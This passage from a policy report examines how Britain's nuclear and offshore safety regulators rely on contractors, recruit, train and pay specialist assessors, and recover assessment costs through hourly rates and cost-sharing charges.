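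A regulator can depend heavily on a contractor that accounts for little of its spending. GRS costs a tiny fraction of ONR's budget, although its four contracts make up £2.2 million of the £7.0 million in ONR's contract list. If ONR has nobody who could run GRS's calculations, losing GRS could delay a reactor assessment. A better measure of dependence on a contractor than its share of spending would be how long each assessment would take to recover if its main contractor left. ONR does not publish anything like this, though it expects licensees to analyse how vulnerable they are to losing their own contractors.

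Low spending can also mean that a regulator is not getting analysis it needs. There is no sign of this at ONR, and a government review, *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* (2022), found that ONR was respected for its technical ability. But a good general reputation does not show that ONR can challenge a contractor in every discipline.

### How it goes wrong

The people who know most about a technology often already work for the industry. Under ONR's 2022 framework, only three firms could supply reactor physics and fault studies (analysis of what happens when something in a reactor goes wrong), and ONR described the market for such expertise as increasingly competitive. When ONR set up the previous framework in 2018, it was already trying to reduce the risk that contractors would be unavailable when needed, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator appoints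 technical support providers*.

The engineering company Amentum works for several parties in Britain's nuclear industry. Rolls-Royce SMR appointed it to help deliver its first small reactors. Amentum also has a role with Great British Energy – Nuclear, the public body developing Britain's first small reactor project, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum, Cavendish Nuclear joint venture gets key UK SMRs role*. World Nuclear News' *Amentum awarded Sizewell C project management contract* reports that it is the delivery partner for the Sizewell C power station. These ties are not improper, but a regulator that refused to hire any firm with them would have few large firms to choose from. A regulator of frontier AI would have a similar problem with private evaluators that already work with the developers.

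The IAEA accepts that a regulator may find no expert without a potential conflict of interest, and says the regulator should then monitor the expert's work closely and check the advice for bias. This is sensible, but only a regulator with strong expertise of its own can do it, and such a regulator has less need for outside experts.

A team can also end up with too little expertise to challenge the reports it buys. The best documented cases come from companies rather than regulators. ONR writes that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion in 2010. It also cites problems that such decisions caused in the construction of new reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland. A regulator that buys advice it cannot check makes the same kind of mistake. The company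 still has its own duty to control the hazard, so the consequences differ, but the regulator could accept a bad safety case or delay a good one.

ONR's contracts suggest that it has had to strengthen its own team in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limitations affect safety. Between 2022 and 2024 it placed five human factors contracts with the consultancy Frazer-Nash, worth about £480,000 in total. One paid for coaching, mentoring and technical review support for ONR's inspectors. Three others paid Frazer-Nash to act as an "Intelligent Customer" while a human factors training programme for the nuclear industry was being developed.

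So ONR bought in the role that is supposed to protect a buyer from its contractors. The stakes were lower than they would be for a safety case, and paying for coaching is a reasonable way to build up a team. But if the firm that coaches the inspectors also provides technical support in the same discipline, as Frazer-Nash does until March 2027, the inspectors may find it harder to disagree with the firm's advice.

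A regulator can also lose knowledge when a contract ends. It keeps the report, but the contractor's staff remember which assumptions were doubtful and which alternatives they tried. ONR's main contract with GRS on the Rolls-Royce reactor was due to finish in May 2026, but questions about a design can continue through construction and operation. If ONR needs the calculation redone after a design change, it may have to go back to GRS or pay another firm to start from scratch.

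Competition makes it harder for ONR to retain knowledge from contracted work. ONR can reopen its new framework after three years and again after six, and better bidders can then replace existing suppliers. That should help with price and quality, but each departing supplier takes some knowledge with it. ONR could reduce the loss by having one of its own assessors work alongside the contractor and by requiring the contractor to hand over its input data and a record of its assumptions.

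### Should regulators buy more?

There is a good case for relying on contractors much more than ONR does. Reactor assessments come in waves, and a regulator that hires for the peak has to find other work for those people afterwards. Consultancies can pay salaries that a public body cannot, and they move their specialists between countries and projects, so their staff may have seen problems that the regulator's staff have not. ONR's *Technical Services Framework* covers contract work in nearly twenty disciplines, from chemistry to protective security. ONR tells licensees that an intelligent customer does not need to be able to do the detailed analysis, and if that is right, a fairly small team might be able to supervise a lot of it.

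Some countries have built permanent institutions to supply regulators with expertise. The IAEA describes technical support organisations, which are separate from the regulator but commit part of their resources to helping it and maintain the expertise to do so. They avoid many of the problems of hiring commercial consultants, because they do not have to win each job and their knowledge stays in one place. But the government or the industry still has to pay for much of their staff's idle time between assessments.

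The limit on using commercial contractors is how much of their work the regulator can supervise properly. Suppose an assessor needs one hour to specify, supervise and review every five hours of contracted work. With the 981 casework hours a year from the earlier example, that assessor could oversee about 4,900 contractor hours, but would have no time left to inspect sites or do assessments personally. Doubling the contracts would require a second assessor. If the regulator cuts its own staff to pay for the contracts, it will soon be accepting reports without reading them carefully.

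It's uncertain how long people can keep judging a kind of analysis they no longer do themselves. Someone who did reactor calculations for ten years can probably review other people's for a while, but the methods change, and a recruit who has only managed contracts lacks that experience. This is a strong reason for a regulator to do some of its technical work in-house even when a contractor would be cheaper.

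A regulator can test its own staff much as ONR tests licensees. It could ask the assessor responsible for a contractor's report to explain, without the contractor in the room, the main assumptions and what would change the conclusion. If the assessor cannot do that, the regulator needs to hire or train someone who can before it buys more advice on the subject.

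## Recruiting, training and keeping specialist assessors

A regulator usually hires people who have done work similar to that of the engineers they will assess. HSE and ONR recruit people in mid-career, mostly from high-hazard industries, and then spend a year or two training them as inspectors. The recruits already know how the plant works, which is very hard to teach in an office. But the regulator must compete with industry for them, and some will later have to assess safety cases from their former employers.

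### Whom the regulators hire

HSE's *Specialist Inspector* advertisement, which closed in May 2026, was for two offshore process engineers willing to retrain. Applicants needed a chemical engineering degree, chartered status (a professional body's recognition of an engineer's competence) and experience equivalent to a senior technical role on a working oil or gas installation. They also needed to have led or supported investigations into serious incidents. Few people could meet all these requirements with less than about ten years in the industry.

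HSE asks somewhat less of its onshore specialists. Its *HM Specialist Inspector* advert, which closed a month earlier, was for three people to examine the risk assessments in COMAH safety reports. Applicants needed a science or engineering degree and experience of assessing major hazards, but not chartered status.

ONR expects all its nuclear safety inspectors to have a degree and chartered membership of a professional body, or equivalent standing, according to its *Band 3 Nuclear Safety Inspector*, a 2026 advertisement for a radiation protection specialist. It is more flexible when recruiting human factors specialists. In ONR's *Help shape the safe future of the UK's nuclear industry*, also from 2026, significant progress towards chartered status was enough. In another human factors advertisement, ONR offered to consider people who had never worked in a high-hazard industry. They would start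 with a structured nuclear training programme, on a different salary.

Inspectors are fairly old compared with most workforces. In June 2021 the average age of nuclear safety inspectors was 47 in Band 3, the grade at which ONR advertises these posts, and 52 in Band 2, the grade above (ONR, 2021). An engineer who joins at 47, trains for two years and retires at 60 gives the regulator only eleven years of fully trained work. Regulators that hire from industry also end up with a similar mix of people. Only 48 of the 270 inspectors in those two grades were women, and ONR says a shortage of experienced female candidates limits whom it can recruit.

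### Training

An experienced engineer who joins a regulator still has to learn the law, how to investigate an accident, when to use enforcement powers, and how to find the weak point in a company's argument without redesigning the plant. All new specialist inspectors at HSE take a two-year Specialist Training Programme, which combines online learning, tutorials and workshops with practical experience. They also have to pass a legal assessment during their probation period. The version of HSE's *HM Specialist Inspector* for process safety engineers says part-time recruits will need to be flexible about their hours for the first two years. HSE's general inspectors instead take a postgraduate diploma that can last up to three years, according to HSE's *Regulators' Training Programme* (2021).

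ONR's basic training is shorter. New Band 3 inspectors get a year of training and mentoring, after which ONR gives them a full warrant, the document that sets out an inspector's legal powers. ONR's training prospectus for 2023/24 (ONR, 2023) lists seven regulatory and legal courses that inspectors must complete before they receive the warrant, covering effective regulation, the legal system, interpreting legislation, investigation, enforcement, nuclear law and personal safety on site. Inspectors must take a legal refresher every five years to keep the warrant.

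Other courses in the prospectus teach assessment itself. One covers the legal basis of assessing a safety case and the criteria for a decision, and another covers the main technical principles. In a day-long "masterclass", inspectors debate past assessments and the lessons to draw from them. A half-day course on control and instrumentation teaches inspectors from other disciplines to notice possible problems and take them to a specialist. ONR has also trained inspectors in sodium-cooled reactors, because few had encountered the technology before companies began proposing it again.

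These courses sit alongside ONR's Regulatory Competency Framework, its description of the skills inspectors need, which ONR reviewed and updated in 2025/26.

A full warrant gives an inspector the power to act, but it does not mean they can assess every safety case alone. A recruit with one year's experience could still misjudge a new reactor design. How long it takes to become ready depends on the person and the case. Someone who has spent twenty years running gas compressors may be able to assess a compressor under supervision almost immediately, but take much longer to learn what to do when the company disagrees.

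Training also takes up qualified staff's time. Prospect found that the two HSE divisions that inspect factories and construction sites had one trainee for every nine qualified inspectors in 2013 and one for about every 1.7 in 2022. Those divisions do not assess safety cases, but a specialist team that hires quickly has the same problem. Prospect also cites a National Audit Office estimate that training accounted for a quarter of costs in HSE's expanding chemicals regulation division.

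The worked example in section 2 gave a requirement of 86 assessors, assuming all were trained. If 6.1 per cent leave each year (ONR's overall turnover in 2025/26), and each replacement spends two years doing half a trained assessor's work and taking up a fifth of a colleague's time, the regulator needs about 94 assessors to do the work of 86. If turnover doubles, it needs about 104. A pay rise that reduces turnover can therefore pay for part of itself, because the regulator needs fewer assessors, though the assumptions about trainees are guesses.

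### What the jobs pay

Advertised pay differs widely between the two regulators and within each. The nuclear salary in the table comes from ONR's *Band 3 Nuclear Safety Inspector Fault Analysis* and the cyber security salary from ONR's *Band 3 Cyber Security and Operational Resilience Inspector*. The last column adds any supplement and the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97 per cent of salary at both regulators.

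| Post | Salary | Supplement | Top of range with supplement and pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE offshore process engineer, 2026 | £73,335–£77,003 | Up to £10,000 | £109,300 |
| HSE onshore risk assessor, 2026 | £55,063–£66,338 | None advertised | £85,600 |
| ONR fault analyst, 2026 | £83,292–£100,032 | None advertised | £129,000 |
| ONR cyber security inspector, 2025 | £68,954–£79,219 | £14,490 | £116,700 |

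HSE's onshore risk assessors and ONR's nuclear fault analysts both judge a company's account of what could go wrong at its site, but ONR's lowest salary for the job is almost £17,000 above HSE's highest. Some of the difference may reflect ONR's stricter entry requirements, but an HSE risk assessor who meets them has a strong financial reason to move to ONR.

Median pay across ONR, including bonuses but not pensions, was £87,184 in 2025/26. That is almost exactly what an HSE offshore specialist would get at the top of the range with the full supplement. Since ONR's median includes its administrators and other support staff, a typical ONR inspector probably earns more.

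The civil service contributes 28.97 per cent of salary to an employee's pension, and a private employer may contribute far less. If an oil company contributed 10 per cent, it would need to pay about £99,400 a year in salary to match the HSE offshore package, and about £117,300 to match the ONR fault analyst's. An engineer who compares only salaries could therefore undervalue the regulator's offer.

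However, the contribution rate measures what the pension costs the employer, and an individual may value the pension at more or less than that. Under the current scheme, each year's work earns a pension of 2.32 per cent of that year's pensionable pay. A year at HSE's top offshore salary adds about £1,790 to the annual pension, payable from 65 or state pension age, whichever is later. The £10,000 supplement adds nothing, because it is not pensionable. The pension is a good offer for a fifty-year-old thinking about retirement, but less useful to a thirty-five-year-old who needs the money now to pay a mortgage.

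Little public evidence compares regulators' pay with what industry pays for equivalent jobs. Prospect compared HSE's pay with six private-sector jobs advertised in 2022, but these were for health and safety managers and consultants. Those jobs are reasonable alternatives for one of HSE's general inspectors, but their salaries are a poor guide to what a chartered offshore engineer could earn. Pay supplements are a better clue to the gap, because a regulator has no reason to pay them where its ordinary salary attracts enough good applicants. ONR pays its cyber security inspectors roughly a fifth on top of their salary. The true gap could be larger, since a regulator can offer only what it can afford or has permission to pay.

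### How ONR became a separate body

Pay was one reason Britain has a separate nuclear regulator. In the late 2000s the nuclear inspectorate was part of HSE and short of inspectors, just as the government was planning new power stations. Tim Stone, a government adviser, reviewed nuclear regulation in 2008 and recommended giving the inspectorate more organisational and financial freedom, partly so that it could recruit and keep the staff it needed. The government set up ONR as an agency of HSE in 2011, and it became an independent public corporation in 2014. The *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* records that the aims of the change included a "fully resourced" regulator.

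The higher salaries in the table are consistent with Stone's argument but don't prove it, because nuclear specialists might have cost more under HSE too. Pay also varies within ONR. In 2021 a Band 2 nuclear safety inspector earned at least £87,171, while a Band 2 inspector of ordinary workplace safety earned at least £67,534. ONR's reason, as summarised by a member of the public in ONR's *Inspector roles and pay* (2021), was that some skills and nuclear experience are scarcer than others. By 2021/22, 313 specialists were on the nuclear safety pay ranges (ONR, 2023).

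Paying more for scarce skills lets a regulator spend its money where it has the most trouble hiring. But the pay of two inspectors of the same grade, perhaps working on the same site, can then differ by £20,000, and the regulator has to keep defending that gap.

### Pay at HSE

HSE kept its other inspectors when the nuclear ones left. According to Prospect's 2023 report, many HSE staff had since lost 20 to 25 per cent of their pay in real terms. HSE had abolished pay progression in 2013, so staff no longer moved up their pay range as they gained experience. To recruit, HSE had to offer newcomers salaries higher up the range, and some started on more than the colleagues training them.

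Prospect's figures need some care because it is the staff's union. It compares pay with average earnings and with the Retail Prices Index, which usually gives a higher inflation rate than the main official measure. The problem with progression doesn't depend on the index, because an onshore specialist who starts at £55,063 and sees no way to reach £66,338 can most easily get a pay rise by leaving.

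Prospect reported that 31 per cent of HSE's staff were over 55, and that the age problem was significant in the two divisions that handle most safety cases. Some specialist teams had so few people that HSE had reorganised them to cover the whole country. Specialists in these teams then spent more time travelling and more nights away from home, which gave them a reason to leave. Prospect said that many members were waiting to see the pay reform HSE was preparing before deciding whether to go.

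### Whether ONR is short of assessors

ONR's staff turnover fell from 6.7 per cent in 2024/25 to 6.1 per cent in 2025/26, and ONR says that the people who left "caused no concern from a capacity perspective". But in its interim report of August 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), led by Fingleton, warned of a "cliff-edge drop in capability due to retirement". It considered a temporary increase in ONR's capacity to lessen the effect.

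| Evidence that ONR has enough people | Evidence that it may soon be short |
|---|---|
| Turnover was low and falling in 2025/26 | Retirement was one of the two main reasons for leaving |
| ONR had no capacity concern about leavers | The Taskforce expected many to retire before ONR could train successors |
| ONR used its own staff for some work it had planned to contract out | ONR's headcount fell by 20 in the year, to 679 |
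| Inspectors' pay is well above HSE's | Nuclear companies plan to hire heavily in the same disciplines |

Both accounts could be right, because turnover counts only the people who have already left and can stay low for years while a workforce ages. In 2021 ONR had 153 Band 2 nuclear safety inspectors, with an average age of 52. It has recruited since then, but many of those inspectors will retire within a few years of each other.

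However, the Taskforce based its warning on the age of the whole nuclear workforce, and did not say how many ONR inspectors were close to retirement. It also relied partly on companies and others who had responded to its call for evidence. ONR knows its staff better, but it has an interest in reassuring Parliament and the companies that pay it.

The fall in headcount deserves more attention than the turnover rate. Turnover of 6.1 per cent means about 42 people left, and since headcount fell by 20, ONR must have recruited only about 22. This could have been deliberate, and some of the posts may not have involved assessment. But a regulator that expects more reactor designs and a wave of retirements would normally want to train more people than it loses.

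An overall rate also doesn't show differences between disciplines. ONR could probably manage if it lost six of its many fault analysts, but losing both specialists in a small field could stop an assessment. The most useful figure would be the number of fully trained assessors in each discipline who could retire within five years, compared with the number in training to replace them. ONR seems to recognise the risk, since it has retention schemes for niche skills and has hired consultants to help it keep the knowledge of staff who leave.

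Between 2021 and 2026, the bottom of ONR's Band 3 nuclear safety pay range rose by 17 per cent and the top by 22 per cent, less than the rise in consumer prices. The most recent award listed in ONR's *Latest pay award* (2026) was 3.25 per cent.

### What the 2025 review recommended

Fingleton's final report, published in November 2025, says that Britain's nuclear sector needs to grow from about 96,000 workers to 120,000 by the early 2030s. To grow that much and replace people who leave or retire, the sector must recruit about 40,000 people in five years. The report forecasts critical shortages of nuclear engineers and safety case experts, whom ONR also wants to recruit.

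The report criticises the pay at "some regulatory bodies" and names the Environment Agency, Natural England (the government's adviser on nature) and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, but not ONR. According to the interim report, the defence regulator was seriously short of staff and depended on contractors because it could not match private-sector salaries. The Taskforce called this a false economy.

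Fingleton recommends that regulators have the flexibility to improve pay and conditions for roles that need technical expertise. He also wants more secondments and more mentoring by experienced staff. These recommendations do not include the temporary boost to ONR's capacity that the Taskforce considered in August.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted both recommendations. It went further than Fingleton on pay by naming ONR among the regulators that need to attract and keep specialists, and said pay for such roles had not kept pace with the skill they require. It promised an implementation plan by summer 2026. It also plans to expand Interchange, a secondment programme across the nuclear sector, from 20 placements in 2026/27 to 160 a year by 2029/30.

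The government will make better pay "contingent on substantial cultural change programmes" led by the regulators' managers, because it does not want to pay more for the same excessive caution. That is understandable, but the Taskforce argued that a lack of experienced people leads to overcautious decisions. An assessor who is unsure of their judgement will ask for another analysis, even when a more experienced one might know it would change nothing. If the Taskforce is right, the regulator has to hire and keep experienced people before its culture can change much.

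The condition could also put pressure on assessors' independence. The government wants new reactors quickly, and the energy department was due to take over sponsorship of ONR in August 2026. If inspectors believe their next pay rise depends on faster approvals, they have a reason to accept a doubtful safety case. The government could reduce this danger by judging cultural change by measures such as how promptly and consistently ONR makes decisions, rather than how many decisions favour companies.

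### Ways to keep assessors, and what can go wrong

A pay supplement is the quickest remedy. A regulator can limit it to the disciplines that need it and stop paying it when the market changes. This suits offshore engineering, where demand for staff rises and falls with the industry. It is also fairly cheap. Paying each of the 86 assessors in the worked example an extra £10,000 a year would cost £860,000 a year, or about £15 per hour of casework, compared with HSE's earlier offshore rate of £322 an hour.

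People soon come to rely on a pay supplement, but HSE reviews its offshore one every year. An engineer deciding whether to leave a permanent job in industry may therefore ignore £10,000 that could disappear the following October. Supplements can also annoy colleagues who do similar work without one.

Letting the regulator set its own salaries is a more lasting solution. It could restore pay progression, so that assessors earn more as they become more useful. But companies might respond by raising their own offers, and since they also pay the regulator's fees, they would be paying for both sets of raises. Regulators can also bid against each other. If ONR raises its pay and attracts risk assessors from HSE, Britain has no more risk assessors than before.

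Apprenticeships increase the total number of specialists, which higher pay alone does not do quickly. ONR has degree apprentices in nuclear engineering, a third of whom are women, so the scheme could also widen the range of people who become inspectors. ONR says the effect on its senior grades will take time. However, a degree apprentice who has never worked at a power station may not notice that a procedure in a safety case would be impossible to follow on a night shift. Companies can also hire away the people a regulator has trained. Prospect says recently trained HSE staff were among those leaving for better-paid private jobs.

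ONR's route for human factors specialists recruited from other sectors falls between the two. They already have professional experience and need only to gain nuclear knowledge. This route probably works less well in disciplines such as reactor physics, where almost everyone with the right background already works in the nuclear sector.

The government plans schemes to bring retired specialists back as mentors and coaches, who could pass on the unrecorded reasoning behind past decisions. Fingleton warns against keeping outdated methods and overly cautious habits in the process. Retired inspectors are probably more useful for explaining old plants than for deciding how to assess a new kind of reactor.

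Secondments give apprentices and long-serving inspectors experience of industry, and let company engineers see how a regulator reaches its decisions. They cost little and may improve safety cases as well as assessments. But according to Fingleton, some employers see Interchange secondments as a recruitment tool, and a regulator that lends out its best assessor may not get them back. Conflict of interest is a more serious problem when a company lends an engineer to the regulator, because the engineer will soon return to managers who decide their next promotion.

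Permanent recruits may also have to assess a former employer's work. Under ETSON's rule, an assessor who helped to write a company's safety case should not assess it. A stricter rule would keep assessors away from everything their former employer submits, but a small regulator could not always follow it. For example, a regulator might have two specialists in each of eight topics, in an industry where half of all specialists have worked for the largest company. If it hires without regard to past employers, there is a 90 per cent chance that both specialists in at least one topic will have worked for that company. With three specialists per topic, the chance that all three will have worked there in at least one topic is still 66 per cent.

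A regulator should record where its assessors have worked and try to hire assessors for each topic from different companies. If a former employee of a company has to help assess its safety case, somebody with no connection to the company can check the conclusions. A rule against assessing a former employer would be easier to apply if it lasted two or three years after the job change than if it were permanent. Former employees are not always lenient, and some know exactly which parts of the company's work to distrust.

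An assessor who hopes to work for a company may avoid upsetting it, and checking their past jobs would not reveal this. The regulator could make assessors wait before joining a company whose safety case they have assessed. Six months on full pay for an ONR fault analyst at the top of the pay range would cost about £64,500, including pension contributions. An unpaid wait would cost the regulator nothing directly, but good engineers might refuse to join the regulator, because in a specialised industry the companies they assess may be the only other employers who need their skills.

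Fingleton argues that restricting movement would make the whole sector less attractive to newcomers. This is a fair objection to a long ban, but a weaker one to narrower rules. A regulator could require assessors to tell their manager as soon as they begin discussing a job with a company, and could take them off that company's cases the same day. Another specialist could then review their recent decisions about the company. This would take a few days' work for each person who leaves to join a duty holder, and the assessor could still take the job.

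## Charging companies for assessment

Companies pay for safety case assessment whether or not they have broken the law. HSE charges for it under its offshore and COMAH regimes. These charges are separate from fee for intervention, which HSE bills to companies found in material breach. ONR has its own charging system. If a regulator could bill only for breaches, it would earn nothing from a company that wrote a good safety case, though the regulator's specialists would still have to read it.

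HSE used a similar argument to extend full charging to pipelines, onshore wells, explosives and offshore wind. It explained in its *Consultation on Proposed Changes to Cost Recovery* (2024) that fee for intervention could not fund planned inspections in these sectors, because HSE receives the money only after an inspector finds something wrong.

### The power to charge and the full cost rule

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets ministers set fees by regulations. For example, regulation 28 of COMAH requires site operators to pay for the authority's work. Some regulations fix the fee, while others, as HSE explains, let it charge up to the reasonable cost of the work. Safety case assessment is charged the second way. ONR gets its powers from six pieces of legislation, including the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and the Energy Act 2013.

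HSE and ONR both follow *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rules for public bodies. Under these rules, a charge should normally recover the full cost of a service, including the assessor's time and a share of the cost of managers, offices and computers. The charge should not make a profit, and a regulator cannot undercharge one company and make up the difference from the others.

HSE gives two reasons for charging. Those who create a risk should pay for regulating it, and people use public services more efficiently when they have to pay for them. The second reason is weaker for safety cases because an operator cannot choose to buy less assessment, though it can reduce its bill by writing a clearer safety case.

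Some work stays free even in these regimes. HSE stops charging for a prosecution in England and Wales once a court has issued a summons. Offshore, HSE does not charge for contesting a company's appeal against an enforcement notice, but it does charge for the time it spent serving the notice, even if the company wins, which seems harsh. HSE also does not charge COMAH operators for handling a formal challenge or a dispute about a bill.

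### How an hourly rate is built

The basic calculation is simple:

Hourly rate = total yearly cost of the activity ÷ chargeable hours in the year

HSE does not include the sums behind its rates in its charging guides, but its partner in offshore regulation has published its own. The Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning (OPRED) is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) and handles the environmental side. DESNZ's *Charging regime for offshore oil and gas activities* (2026) gives these costs for OPRED's environmental specialists:

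| Cost | £ million | £ per chargeable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, including national insurance and pensions | 7.06 | 139.50 |
| Support and IT | 4.55 | 89.90 |
| Corporate costs, including offices | 1.35 | 26.70 |
| **Total** | **12.96** | **256.10** |

OPRED divides the total by 50,603 hours. It allows 1,243 hours a year for each specialist, after subtracting leave, bank holidays, training and staff management, so the rate covers about 41 specialists. Pay comes to about £173,000 per specialist, far more than one is likely to earn, so the figure probably includes managers and support staff too.

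The previous rate was £210, so companies faced a 22 per cent rise, which OPRED's *Cost Recovery for Offshore Petroleum Functions* (2026) confirms. Part of the rise corrected a mistake, because OPRED had been recovering only some of what it spent on its online portal and on advice from nature conservation bodies. A regulator can recover its full costs only if its accounts include them all, and here the public had presumably been paying the difference.

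The 50,603 hours in this calculation are the hours OPRED's specialists could charge for, but DESNZ says that staff have historically spent only 60 per cent of their time on work whose cost can be recovered. It therefore expects about £8.9 million from environmental fees, although the specialists and their administrative support staff cost £14.8 million. A planner who assumed that OPRED would bill every available hour would overestimate its income from these fees by two-thirds.

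At 60 per cent, each specialist bills about 746 hours a year, fewer than the 981 casework hours assumed in section 2. To recover the specialists' whole cost from those hours, OPRED would have to charge about £427 an hour. But that rate would cover work that the law may not allow OPRED to charge companies for, so the money for that work has to come from another source.

### HSE's rates

HSE (2026) raised its rates by about 3 per cent from 1 April 2026. These are some of them:

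| Regime | Before April 2026 | From 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | £322 | £332 |
| Wind and marine energy | £246 | £253 |
| COMAH | £212 | £218 |
| Onshore oil, gas and geothermal wells | £204 | £210 |
| Oil, gas and chemical pipelines | £173 | £178 |
| Explosives | £145 | £149 |

An hour of offshore regulation costs £114 more than an hour of COMAH regulation. Higher pay explains only a small part of the difference. At the top of the advertised pay ranges, an offshore process engineer costs HSE about £23,700 a year more than an onshore risk assessor, including pension contributions. That is about £19 an hour when spread over 1,243 hours.

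The rest probably comes from indirect costs. HSE says these are specific to each regime, so the offshore rate has to cover offshore guidance, research and management, and there are only a few hundred installations to spread those costs over. The cost of getting inspectors to the heliport may also raise the rate, because HSE has to recover it that way. Offshore specialists may have fewer chargeable hours than their COMAH colleagues, which would raise the rate even if they cost the same to employ.

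HSE's offshore rate is more than seven times an assessor's hourly pay. With the full supplement, the best-paid process engineer in the advertisement from section 4 earns £87,003, or £45 for each of the 1,924 hours in 260 working days. Pension and national insurance contributions raise the cost to about £63 an hour. Those hours include holidays and training. If HSE could charge for 1,243 of them, as OPRED assumes, the engineer would cost £98 per chargeable hour.

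That leaves £234 for everything else. HSE lists line managers, support staff, buildings, IT, travel, training, insurance, outside suppliers and the work of keeping inspectors' decisions consistent. The £98 could be too low, because HSE's engineers may have fewer chargeable hours than OPRED's specialists. Even so, a new regulator that set its rate by adding a modest margin to salaries would lose money on every case.

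### What a company pays for one safety case

HSE took 814 hours to assess the floating production unit with wells on the seabed. At the current rate, that would cost £270,248. The example below includes this assessment and assumes a further 40 hours of advice before submission, 60 hours from OPRED's specialists and one typical inspection by three inspectors.

| Work | Billed by | Hours | Rate | Charge |
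|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice before submission | HSE | 40 | £332 | £13,280 |
| Assessment of the safety case | HSE | 814 | £332 | £270,248 |
| First offshore inspection | HSE | 222 | £332 | £73,704 |
| Environmental specialists | OPRED | 60 | £256 | £15,360 |
| **Total** | | **1,136** | | **£372,592** |

HSE sends invoices every quarter, so the company would receive the assessment charge in two or three parts. Each invoice lists the inspectors and the date, place, activity and hours of their work, and the company has thirty days to pay it. If one specialist has spent 200 hours on a topic that took 100 on a similar platform, the company can see that and ask why.

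HSE's new rates do not apply to work already under way on 1 April 2026, so an assessment that began in March would cost £8,140 less than one of the same length that began in April.

These bills are large but small compared with what a safety case can lead a company to spend. The pipework modifications in Wilkinson's example cost over twenty times the assessment charge given here.

COMAH bills are lower for the same number of hours. The refinery report that took HSE 996 hours to assess would cost £217,128 today, plus the environment agency's charge. If HSE hires a contractor to examine part of a report, it bills the actual cost separately. It does not bill COMAH operators directly for travel, so operators of remote sites do not pay extra.

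### How ONR charges

ONR shares out its actual costs after spending the money, instead of fixing an hourly rate in advance. ONR's *How we charge for nuclear regulation* describes three kinds of cost. ONR bills pass-through costs, such as a technical support contract for one reactor design, straight to the company concerned. Direct costs cover inspection, assessment and enforcement. Indirect costs cover running the organisation, including IT, offices and setting standards. ONR divides direct and indirect costs among companies and government bodies according to the time its staff recorded on each.

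In ONR's illustration, the total cost is £50 million, of which £10 million is passed through. One company accounts for 20 per cent of the recorded days, so it pays 20 per cent of the remaining £40 million, or £8 million. It also pays £4 million in pass-through costs, for a total of £12 million.

ONR updates the shares every month, so one company's bill can rise because of changes at other sites. Suppose the other sites need less attention and total recorded days fall by 10 per cent, while ONR's costs stay the same. The company's share rises from 20 to about 22 per cent, and it pays nearly £0.9 million more for the same amount of ONR's time.

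ONR calls this method "far less risky" for everyone than fixed unit costs. It is certainly less risky for ONR, which recovers what it spends however much work there is. HSE could face a shortfall if it set a rate and then charged for fewer hours than expected. Under ONR's method the companies carry that risk, and ONR accepts that it needs to make its charges less volatile and easier to forecast.

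ONR bills companies only for what it has spent, so they pay less when it spends less than planned, as it did on technical support in 2025/26.

ONR charges applicants as well as licensees. It can charge for reactor design assessments and pre-licensing advice, so a company can owe it money years before it has a site licence. In 2025/26 design assessments brought in £18.1 million, compared with £58.0 million from the licensing of nuclear installations and £14.2 million from civil nuclear security. The power to charge applicants matters for any regulator whose first work will be with companies that do not yet have permission to operate.

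ONR spent £105.7 million in 2025/26 and received £98.5 million from the nuclear industry. Most of the difference came from government. A government grant, about 4.65 per cent of the 2026/27 budget, covers work that ONR may not charge industry for, such as fire safety and parts of transport regulation. The government also pays for prosecutions through a ring-fenced grant and gets back any costs the court awards.

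ONR's spending works out at about £161,000 for each of its 658 full-time equivalents. Staff costs make up £116,000 of this. The rest includes technical support, research, IT, travel, training, buildings and £2.2 million of security vetting charges that ONR passes on to companies. The £161,000 is an average across all staff, including accountants and administrators. If half the staff were assessors, ONR would be spending about £321,000 per assessor. A budget for a new regulator can use either figure, but multiplying £161,000 by the number of assessors alone would leave out the cost of all other staff.

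### Other ways to pay for a regulator

HSE charges fixed fees for simple work. According to HSE, a company pays £27 to register work with ionising radiation, but £234 an hour for assessment and inspection if the work is risky enough to need consent. Applying for an adventure activities licence costs £715. Fixed fees suit applications that each take about the same time, like the routine dust control plans in the coal mines Braithwaite describes.

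Fixed fees suit safety cases badly. The five offshore cases in section 2 took an average of 593 hours to assess, so a fixed fee would have to be about £197,000 to cover their cost. The operator of the small unattended platform would then pay more than four times what its assessment cost, and the operator of the novel floating vessel would pay about half. The regulator could set different fees for different types of installation, but it would have to guess the fee for new technologies, which it has the least experience assessing.

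An annual levy spreads the cost of assessment over every company in the industry. In the worked example in section 2, 56,520 hours of casework for 320 installations at £332 an hour comes to £18.8 million, or about £58,600 per installation. Under hourly charging, the owner of an installation that needed only a 15-hour review in a quiet year would pay £4,980. That owner would dislike the levy, but it would let the regulator keep its specialists through a year with few new cases.

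| Method | Predictability | Small firms | Training and investment | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly charges | Companies know the rate but not the hours | Simple cases cost less | The rate can cover training, but income falls when casework does | Payment does not depend on the decision |
| Fixed fees | Companies know the cost; the regulator pays for overruns | Unfair if simple and complex cases cost the same | Little to spare if cases take longer than expected | The regulator has a reason to hurry |
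| Annual levies | Good for both sides | Depends on how the levy is divided | Can pay for staff between cases | Large payers may press for a smaller levy |
| Tax funding | No bill for companies; the regulator waits for the government's budget | No charge | Depends on ministers | Free of payers, but exposed to ministers |

Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, relies mainly on levies. Operators pay an annual safety case levy for each facility, and they pay more for more complex types, which makes the charge less unfair than a flat levy. But NOPSEMA's income still depends on the number of facilities, which can fall as an oil field ages even though old platforms may need closer inspection.

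Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, apart from some excluded activities. The Commission bills applicants and licensees by the hour for work on their own cases, and recovers most of the rest through annual fees on licensees. The 2024 ADVANCE Act reduced the hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors by excluding overheads. This makes reviews cheaper for applicants with no income from electricity, but others have to cover the overheads.

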